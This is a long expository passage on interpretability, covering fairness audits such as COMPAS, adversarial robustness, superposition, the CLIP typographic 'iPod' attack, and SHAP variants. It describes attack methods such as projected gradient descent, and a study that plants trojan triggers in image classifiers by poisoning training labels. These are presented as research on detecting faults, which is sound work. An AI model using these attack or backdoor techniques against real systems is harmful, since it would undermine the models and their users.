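ProPublica also made a claim about how the score works, which it had to infer because the formula was secret. It fitted a regression to the scores and found that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants of similar age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age bands, treating everyone in a band as the same age. Black defendants in the data were younger, with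 a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. If the score falls steadily with age, this regression may attribute part of the effect of age to race.

To estimate the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues plotted each defendant's raw score against their age and traced the lower edge of the cloud of points. Defendants on this edge should have nothing else, such as earlier arrests, raising their scores. According to Northpointe's documentation, the edge should be a straight line, but it was a curve. Each extra year lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, but by only 0.021 after age 50. On this estimate, the six years between the two median ages account for about 0.34 points.

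The researchers then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the remainder, first from criminal history alone and then with race added. Adding race reduced the typical prediction error by only about 2% to 3% across four kinds of model and two COMPAS scores. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This weakens ProPublica's claim about the formula but does not establish what COMPAS does. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items for two of its five components, which cover education, work and substance abuse. They therefore could not examine the question they give as a worrying example, about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining score, so the score must also depend on something unidentified. The researchers acknowledge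 that only the designers could verify their reconstruction.

They also argue that ProPublica's error rates are poor evidence of bias. To show why, they tested a completely transparent rule that predicts rearrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. In their abstract they call an age-only model as "unfair" as COMPAS, but COMPAS has the larger gap in their detailed results. They add that ProPublica's analysts treated age and criminal history as acceptable reasons for a higher score in their regression, so the analysts should not object to an error gap that those factors produce.

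The last step does not quite follow, because a person can accept age as a reason for a higher score and still object when the resulting mistakes fall mostly on one group. But the age rule makes the disagreement much easier to discuss. Everyone can see what the rule uses, so people can move on to debating whether courts should penalise youth.

Rudin and colleagues' strongest case for transparency concerns individual defendants. Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole after someone entered an item wrongly on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. Publishing the formula would have given him a way to challenge the decision, even if COMPAS met every statistical test of fairness between groups.

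### When the model predicts the wrong thing

An audit can find a lot without a readable model. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The software did not use race as an input, but they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

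The software predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because of unequal access to care. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, but one will cost $8,000 next year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, will cost $5,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as needing less help.

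Reading such a model might not have revealed the problem. It had no weight on race to inspect, and its weights on past costs and diagnoses could all look sensible, since those features do predict future costs. Splitting the gap by feature would not have helped either. The audit compared patients with the same score and found a gap in their health, which the score did not measure, so there was no gap in scores to split.

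Other kinds of transparency could have helped. A clear statement that the software predicted costs would have given a doctor or health economist reason to ask whether spending reflected need equally well for everyone. Developers could also have trained a readable model of costs with race included, as a diagnostic only. If its curves had shown lower costs for Black patients than for other patients with the same diagnoses, that would have been a warning like the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. But to learn how much harm the software was doing, someone would still have had to compare its scores with a separate measure of health.

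COMPAS raises a similar concern, because it predicts arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, both the defendants' records and the outcomes used to check the score will reflect that difference.

Even an audit of scores may not measure what happens to people. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with real outcomes, and that researchers have to study the organisations that use it. If judges follow a high score for one group and overrule it for another, people with the same score will still receive different sentences.

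### Can simplicity create unfairness?

Readable models may be easier to check for discrimination, but simplifying a model can hurt a disadvantaged group. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) prove this harm for a broad class of simple models.

They imagine an organisation that ranks applicants by qualification. Qualification depends only on an applicant's features, so two people with the same features are equally qualified whichever group they belong to. But fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that make an applicant highly qualified. A simple model, such as a short decision tree, sorts applicants into cells. Each cell contains everyone who shares certain feature values, whatever their other features, and the model gives them all the cell's average score.

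Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. In this illustration with invented numbers, the college has 200 applicants with identical grades and admits 100. Group A and the disadvantaged group D each have 100 applicants. Sixty applicants in group A and 30 in group D have written strong essays. The table compares four ways to choose whom to admit, with expected numbers rounded.

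| How the college chooses | Admitted from group D | Admitted with strong essays |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 50 | 45 |
| Ignores essays but prefers the group with better essays on average | 0 | 60 |
| Admits group D's strong essay writers first, then draws lots | 59 | 55 |
| Reads all essays and admits strong writers first | 36 | 90 |

The first two rows illustrate one of their results. When the college read essays, it had no reason to consider an applicant's group. Once it stops reading them, group membership becomes a clue to how well an applicant writes, and a college that wants good writers gains an incentive to reject group D. The 30 strong writers in that group then have no way to show their ability. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. In a field experiment by Agan and Starr,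 racial gaps in callbacks grew after such policies took effect, perhaps because employers had begun to guess from race who had a record.

The other result is that for every simple model of this kind, some more complex model does at least as well on both quality and the share admitted from group D, however many applicants the college admits, and strictly better for some number of them. The third row is an example, since it improves on drawing lots in both columns.

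However, added complexity does not always help group D. Reading everyone's essays, as in the last row, gives the college far more good writers but fewer students from group D than drawing lots. The rule that improves both numbers treats the groups differently, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that the law may prohibit this for some attributes.

Their theorem also covers only models that put different applicants into the same cell and score them by the cell's average. An additive model that keeps every column does not do this, so the theorem does not apply to many of the readable models that Rudin and others recommend. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that other definitions of simplicity may lead to different results. They also assume that the college knows each applicant's true qualifications. With limited data, a complex model can fit noise and rank people less accurately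 than a simple one.

Someone looking for discrimination should check which columns the designers removed from the data. A five-rule model may contain nothing objectionable and still disadvantage people whose strengths appear only in those columns.

### How people judge fairness from explanations

An accurate explanation helps people detect discrimination only if it leads them to the right judgement, and Deck and colleagues report mixed evidence that explanations do this. Some studies they cite found that certain explanations help people recognise unfairness in some settings. In one review, perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand that outcomes were biased, which is the effect a useful explanation should have.

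Other experiments are less encouraging. Shulner-Tal and colleagues found that people judged fairness mainly by whether the decision was favourable, and tended to call a rejection unfair whatever explanation came with it. Angerschmid and colleagues found that explanations could raise trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario had led participants to expect an unfair model. So a lender can learn very little about whether its model is fair from users saying that it seems fairer after they read its explanations.

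Proxies make the judgement harder. An attribution chart for the postcode lender would show "postcode" at the top and "group" at zero, which would reassure someone looking for a protected attribute. The chart would omit the reason for concern, which is that 80% of group A lived in the excluded postcode. The chart for the university that adds 10 points would mislead in the opposite direction, because the model's heavy reliance on group membership looks like discrimination although it equalises admissions.

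Deck and colleagues make the same criticism of LIME and SHAP as aids for people who can overrule a model. These methods show whether a model uses protected attributes, which is an unreliable sign of whether its outcomes are fair. Research they cite found that such explanations do not reliably help people make outcomes more equal. A user would probably do better with a chart that also showed the approval rates and how each feature varies between groups.

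Many of the studies treat higher perceived fairness as a success, but an explanation of a discriminatory model should make people think worse of it. Deck and colleagues therefore recommend that designers aim for people to see a system as fair if and only if it is fair.

### Explanations that work worse for some groups

Explanations may also be less accurate for the people most at risk of discrimination. When a post hoc method approximates an opaque model, its fidelity, or how closely it matches the model, can be high for a large group and low for a small one. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the model's decision for 95% of 900 majority applicants but only 65% of 100 minority applicants. Its overall fidelity is 92%, but an investigator who uses it to learn why the model rejects minority applicants will be relying on a description that is wrong for 35% of them.

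In a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard report that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities, and they credit this finding to Begley and colleagues (2020). Deck and colleagues instead describe Begley's work as a method for measuring how much each feature contributes to unfairness. For unequal explanation quality, they cite Dai and colleagues and *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), by Balagopalan and colleagues, who argue that a gap in fidelity is itself unfair. A transparent model avoids this problem, although its curves can still fit a small group poorly.

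Popoola and Sheppard propose a general standard for fair explanations:

P(E(X) | Xrel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | Xrel = x, A = b)

E(X) is the explanation a person receives, Xrel contains the features relevant to the task, and a and b are two values of the protected attribute A. People who match on every relevant feature should receive the same range of explanations whichever group they belong to. Deciding what counts as relevant is difficult. If the lender counts postcode as relevant, excluding the neighbourhood passes the test, because applicants from there get the same explanation in both groups.

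Where people agree on the list, the standard can reveal unequal treatment that approval rates miss. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The lender approves both, but the explanations show that the model penalised one more heavily for debt. If both had slightly larger debts, only one might get the loan. The difference could come from the explanation method, so an auditor would need to check it, which they can do by comparing the two applicants' scores as their debts increase.

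Popoola and Sheppard argue that post hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. People can make an opaque model's explanations look fair when the model is not.

Counterfactual examples can also show that a model makes approval harder for one group than another, even when it approves both at the same rate. Suppose a lender rejects 30% of applicants in each group, and an analyst calculates the smallest rise in income that would have led to approval for each rejected applicant. The average might be £1,000 in one group and £6,000 in the other. Deck and colleagues note that ordinary fairness measures miss such differences because they count only the decisions. They also cite Slack and colleagues' warning that common methods for finding these counterfactuals can hide the gap, so an auditor should check the figures by entering the higher incomes into the model.

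## Does seeing how a model works show where it will break?

The smallest change that reverses a model's decision can also show how fragile the model is. A bank would expect its fraud detector to clear a flagged account once the suspicious payments were removed. If changing each of 1,000 payments by a penny also cleared the account, the bank would have a serious problem. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues claimed in their survey that interpretability helps people find such small but decisive changes.

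Adversarial perturbations and changed conditions need different tests. An attacker chooses a perturbation to fool a particular model, so a tester looks for the small change that produces the worst result. Nobody chooses a new hospital scanner or a dirty camera lens to fool a model, so a tester measures the average result on a new set of inputs. Tests of this second kind, using X-rays from other hospitals, revealed the weakness of the COVID-19 networks.

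### Many small weights

The input gradient measures how quickly a model's score changes as each input changes. If the gradient for a pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its input gradient is its list of weights.

Suppose an attacker can change every input by at most e. The most damaging choice is to push each input in whichever direction hurts, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

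largest shift = e · Σi |wi|

An attack might change each input by up to e = 0.02, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If a model uses 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, the attack can shift its score by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2. If a model uses five features, each with a weight of 0.5, the attack can shift its score by only 0.02 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the scores are log-odds, the attack can lower the probability of "cat" from 73% to 27% in the first model, but only to 72% in the second.

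On an attribution map, the five heavy features look like a weak point. The 10,000 pixels appear as a faint, even haze, although the model that uses them is 40 times more sensitive. Testing with random noise would also miss this weakness. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundredth of the worst case. Someone who can read the weights can calculate the worst case exactly, but has to add them up to do so.

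Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind for deep networks, in which small perturbations accumulate through the layers, according to Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A deep network's slopes vary from one input to the next, so the formula holds only for very small changes. Attackers therefore recalculate the gradient as they go. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

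x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇x loss))

Each step changes every pixel's value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss, and "clip" keeps each value within e of the original.

Gradient-based attacks are very effective at using a model's inner workings to find faults, but a computer does the inspecting, not a person. A successful attack proves that the model is fragile, while a failed one proves much less, because the gradient can miss a weakness. For example, many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. The slope is then zero, even if a slightly larger change would switch the unit on. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, get around this problem by adding a little noise before calculating the gradient.

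### When the explanation changes but the prediction does not

Changing slopes also make explanations unstable. For example, if a model's score is the larger of two features, with values of 0.50 and 0.49, the gradient attributes the score entirely to the first feature. If the second rises by 0.02, the score rises only to 0.51, but the gradient now attributes it entirely to the second.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, searched for small changes to images that would substantially change the explanation while leaving the predicted label the same. Lipton's warning about saliency maps concerns the same weakness.

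Both explanations in the two-feature example are correct, since each describes the model accurately at one point, but the first explanation is unreliable for predicting what the model does on nearby inputs. An engineer who sees that only the first feature matters may conclude that errors in the second are harmless, when even a tiny error is enough to make that conclusion wrong. Averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input would give each feature about half the credit, which describes the model better on nearby inputs but explains the original prediction less exactly.

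### Patterns that people cannot see

Even a stable explanation may be no use to a person if the model relies on something people can't perceive. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this is common. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the correct label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other:

average of y · f(x) > 0

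It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change δ:

average of [ smallest y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a measure of ear shape averages +1 in pictures of dogs and −1 in pictures of cats, while a measure of a faint stripe pattern averages +0.1 and −0.1. An attacker who can shift either measure by 0.2 can lower the dog average for ear shape from 1 to 0.8, which still indicates a dog, but can lower the dog average for stripes from 0.1 to −0.1, which indicates a cat. The stripes are a useful but non-robust feature. Standard training still teaches models to use them because it rewards only accuracy.

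To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary pictures and perturbed each one until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the picture as that class, so one that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Some of the new network's accuracy could have come from visible features, because the perturbations may have strengthened them slightly. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind.

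A harder version of the experiment deals with that objection by making the target class depend on the original one, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled "cat". Visible features now pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and a network that relied on them would do badly on normal pictures. The network still classified 43.7% of normal pictures correctly, so much of what it learned must have come from the perturbations.

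Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures so that they mainly contained features used by a robust network. Standard training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When they used a standard network's features instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no resistance. So fragility depends partly on the data, not only on the training method.

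"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. It adds that methods designed to produce tidier explanations may hide features the model uses. A heat map that neatly outlines a dog's ears could therefore be less accurate than one that looks like static.

This seriously limits what people can find by inspection, but it does not apply to every fault. A person can still recognise a hospital tag, and an experiment can still show that a model uses something invisible. Other researchers dispute how strange the hidden patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions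 whether non-robust features are useful in general, since features as useful as natural ones should also help a network learn good representations of images.

Some attacks may involve no meaningful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of trained parameters. If some attacks exploit patterns in the data and others exploit such bugs, studying the data can reveal only some of a model's weaknesses.

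### Robust models and readable gradients

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which teaches it to give the right answer on inputs altered to fool it. Unexpectedly, this also makes the network's input gradients match human perception much better, which Tsipras and colleagues were the first to notice, according to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). A robust network's gradient tends to pick out the parts of an object a person would look at, whereas a standard network's usually looks like random noise.

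The example with ears and stripes shows why this might happen. If the two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 for ear shape and 0.1 for stripes, they separate dogs from cats equally well. The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance. That weight is 1/1 = 1 for ears and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for stripes, so the classifier's gradient is mostly in the direction of stripes.

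Ilyas and colleagues show mathematically that, for this kind of model, robust training behaves as if every feature varied more than it does. With one setting of their formula, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.46 and 0.31, so the weights become about 0.69 and 0.33. The ears now dominate the gradient, and a person can recognise them.

The link between robustness and readable gradients could still be a side effect of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested this in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its answers on many noisy copies of an input. They adjusted pictures to raise the score for a chosen class. With a standard network, this usually yields a grainy version of the original picture, but with smoothed networks, as with adversarially trained ones,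 the pictures came to resemble the class. Two different ways of making a classifier robust therefore both produce readable gradients.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks directly to have readable gradients. The networks became significantly more robust, and better alignment gave more robustness. This is good evidence for a causal link in both directions, although readability itself may not be what protects the network. The training might also make the gradients smaller, which would reduce the largest possible shift in the network's output regardless of readability. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare networks whose gradients differ in readability but not in size.

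More robustness does not always make a model's gradients easier to read. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* distinguishes weak, intermediate and excessive robustness, which affect readability and accuracy differently. Attacking a network is a better way to find out whether it resists small perturbations than judging how its gradient looks.

### Overlapping features inside the network

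More recent work looks for the source of adversarial weakness in how networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory. Overlap works because most features are absent from any given input, so they seldom interfere with one another. The reading for feature j is

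reading of j = aj + Σi≠j ai (vi · vj)

Here ai is the strength of feature i, vi is its direction, vi · vj measures how much two directions overlap, and the sum is the interference.

Suppose 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05. A normal picture without a dog contains three of them at full strength, which raises the "dog" reading by 0.15, so the network can learn to ignore readings below 0.2. An attacker can instead raise all 100 features by 0.1 each. As with the 10,000 pixels, each change is too small to notice, but together they raise the reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is above that cutoff.

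Gorton and Lewis tested this idea in small artificial networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They increased superposition by making the features rarer in the training data, and the networks generally became easier to attack. The trend reversed briefly when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the one with standard training had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

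Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image network is weaker, because nobody can adjust its superposition directly. They compared standard and robust versions of ResNet18 using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's internal activity from a small number of features. The robust versions were easier to rebuild, which they take as a sign of less superposition. However, Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well on several common evaluations, so a good score does not prove that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

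Another result fits the theory better. In the last stage of ResNet18, normal images activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features, while images attacked with projected gradient descent activated an average of 351. One would expect this increase if attacks work by raising many features a little, though other accounts of adversarial examples may predict it too.

Stevinson and colleagues went further and predicted the attacks themselves. They built networks that squeeze evidence for k classes through a layer of only m numbers, with m smaller than k. If We is the matrix that maps inputs into that layer, and wj and wk are the directions for the current and target classes, the best attack is proportional to

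We⊤(wk − wj)

Projected gradient descent then searched for attacks without using this formula. The attacks it found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored about 0. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own direction, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

The same approach helps explain why an attack on one network often fools another. When features in the training data were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations made the networks arrange them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

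The researchers next tried vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that makes the model label a truck as a "car" might also lower its score for "horse" and raise its score for "ship". The researchers used the overlaps between class directions to predict these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual side effects when the layer had two dimensions. The correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class.

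The network with two dimensions was also less accurate (58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten), and the closest match therefore comes from an unusually narrow network. The researchers calculated the correlations from successful attacks, so some attacks still fooled the wider network. This means overlap between classes can't fully explain why attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues accept this, saying that superposition is sufficient for adversarial weakness but not necessary.

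The theory matters for transparency because, if attacks accidentally activate many ordinary features, a tool that separates those features could show a person what happened. No readable explanation could do this if attacks exploit patterns that people can't perceive, which is the limit Ilyas and colleagues describe. So far, the accurate predictions come from small networks or from the final layer, where researchers already know what each direction means.

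### Text labels and CLIP

A study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, suggests that internal analysis can help people anticipate a failure they can understand. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in different forms. One neuron responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider".

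If a written word activates the same neuron as the thing it names, writing the word on another object might make the model misclassify that object. OpenAI's announcement of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reported that images of text could often control the neurons, which gave a simple way to attack CLIP. When the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, according to HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021).

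The project's list of contributions suggests that someone understood part of the mechanism before anyone tested the failure systematically. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read. After the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images, he proposed these attacks as a research direction, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that they worked.

This is a success for understanding a model, but it doesn't show that studying neurons was essential. Radford may have noticed from CLIP's outputs that it could read. A tester who knew that CLIP had learned from images paired with text could also have thought of putting a misleading label on an apple. A prediction like this is possible because people can put the mechanism, "it reads labels", into words, and that description suggests an experiment. A weakness spread across 10,000 pixels can't be described that way and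 doesn't suggest an experiment.

### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 known faults in image classifiers to measure how often interpretability tools help people find them. Each fault was a trojan, a hidden rule that makes the model give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. They planted each one by adding the trigger to a small share of the training pictures and changing the labels, or by changing the labels of pictures that already contained it. For patch and style triggers, they altered one picture in 3,000. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

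| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted onto a picture | A smiley face makes the model answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in a picture | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

They first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using pictures that already contained a patch. A good heat map should highlight the patch. Most methods struggled to do better than a simple edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without using any information about the model. This agrees with the finding by Adebayo and colleagues that heat maps can highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not a model relies on it.

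In practice, an engineer may have no picture that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine feature synthesis methods, which create new pictures. Most of these start with a random pattern and adjust it to raise the model's score for a class, such as "cicada". If something like a fork appears, a person may be able to guess the trigger. One of the researchers' own methods then searches a collection of real photographs for those that produce similar activity in the network, because people find real objects easier to name.

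They showed the results to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw all nine. Participants had to choose each trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. Even a 50% score would mean that only about 43% had recognised the trigger, if everyone else guessed. Combining all nine methods gave the best average, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked for the style triggers, and the blurred backgrounds in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues were similarly hard to detect.

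Finding a real fault would be harder in some respects. The methods were aimed at the class that the trigger produced, and survey participants chose from eight possible answers, whereas an engineer might have 1,000 classes to check and no such list. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers usually create stronger associations than natural faults do. But an engineer can follow up a vague picture with experiments, which the participants could not do. For example, an engineer who sees a few metal prongs can paste forks, combs and rakes into other photographs and see which ones change the model's classification.

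### Equal scores, different failures

An explanation of one model may not apply to another from the same training process. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave differently elsewhere. The data don't determine which features these models should use, so the features a model does use can depend on an arbitrary choice. In the usual account of shortcuts, by contrast, using a bad feature improves a model's performance on the training data, so every model trained on them should have the same fault.

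One such choice is the random seed, a number that sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds, and 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, that shared most of their training and differed in the final stage. They tested both groups on normal ImageNet pictures, on damaged versions of those pictures, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

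| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Severely altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on normal pictures, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. The two accuracies were only weakly related, so a developer can't use the normal test score to choose the sturdier copy. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the normal ImageNet pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

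Medical models showed similar differences. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting point of the last training stage. The versions' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on images from familiar cameras. Two versions were equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. Among ten versions of a skin-disease classifier, accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance easily explains, though the researchers call this result exploratory.

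Explanations might help distinguish such models before they are used in new conditions. In experiments with the language model BERT, D'Amour and colleagues found that versions trained with different seeds differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. An explanation could reveal a shortcut that can be named, like this one. UNMASK distinguished BERT from RoBERTa in this way, though those are different models, not copies of the same one.

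The eye-disease networks would be harder to tell apart this way. Heat maps from two versions might look alike on pictures from the familiar cameras, where the versions behave alike. The maps might also differ harmlessly, since two sound networks can use somewhat different pixels. Testing both versions on a few hundred pictures from the new camera would be a more direct check. D'Amour and colleagues had 287 such pictures, enough to show that the versions varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. An explanation is most valuable when those pictures don't exist yet, since it may suggest which conditions to collect pictures for first.

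Developers also have to repeat their checks after retraining a model. Even if an engineer inspects a network and finds that it ignores the hospital's tag, retraining it on the same X-rays with a different random seed may produce a network that uses the tag and gets the same test score.

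## Does an explanation separate causes from correlations?

Engineers use explanations to learn about a network, such as whether it uses a hospital's tag. People also use explanations to learn about the world, such as whether a treatment saves lives or a pollutant lowers house prices. An explanation that describes the model correctly can still mislead them about the world.

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' grades and wants to estimate how many hours each student studied. Studying raises grades, so the two are associated in the data, and she can train a model to predict hours from grades. Entering a higher grade raises the model's estimate, but giving a student five extra points doesn't change how long that student studied.

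People often confuse three statements about a feature: it is associated with the outcome in the data, changing it changes the model's output, and changing it changes the outcome in the world. In the example of grades and hours, the first two are true and the third is false.

A behavioural audit can show whether a feature affects a model's output, but testing whether the feature has an effect in the world is harder. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box*, calls these two problems "explaining a machine" and "explaining the real world". The main threat to a causal claim is an unmeasured confounder. An auditor can rule this out for a model by changing an input directly, because the model's output depends only on its inputs. To establish an effect in the world, a researcher has to run an experiment or assume that the data include every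 important confounder.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

SHAP scores are meant to describe a model's output, but there are two ways to calculate them, and they can disagree about which features matter. The Shapley value of feature i is

φi = ΣS [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over every such set. The value v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket measures how much revealing feature i changes that average. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

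A model can't run with missing inputs, so the method has to fill them in. The conditional version uses values that occur in the data alongside the known ones. The interventional version draws values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known ones.

Suppose a house has a barometer in the hall and another in the kitchen. Let x1 be 1 when the hall barometer shows low pressure and 0 when it doesn't, and let x2 be the same for the kitchen barometer. Each is 1 on half of all days, and they always agree. A model predicts storms from the hall barometer alone, so f = x1. The table gives the average outputs for a day when both barometers show low pressure.

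| Known features | v(S), conditional | v(S), interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hall only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the kitchen reading is known and the hall reading is not. In the conditional version, the hall barometer must then also read 1. The interventional version gives it a reading from a random day, which is 1 half the time.

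With two features there are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. The conditional scores are

hall: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

kitchen: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

and the interventional scores are

hall: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

kitchen: ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same function to argue for the interventional version. The model ignores x2, so they consider any nonzero score for x2 a mistake. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers given to the algorithm. The real kitchen barometer carries information about the one in the hall, but typing a new value for x2 doesn't change x1.

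The researchers who introduced SHAP proposed the conditional version in theory, but their software approximated it with the interventional version because the conditional one is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version was the right choice, and they warn against changing the software to approximate the conditional version more closely.

They also compared the two versions on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. The interventional scores came closer to this standard. But for a linear model the interventional formula produces exactly this standard, so the experiment could hardly have favoured the conditional version.

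*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposing view, held by some researchers, that a score should reflect the information a feature carries even if the model never uses the feature directly. On that view, the kitchen barometer should get some credit. Conditional scores reflect this kind of information, so they can also pick up proxies for a protected attribute.

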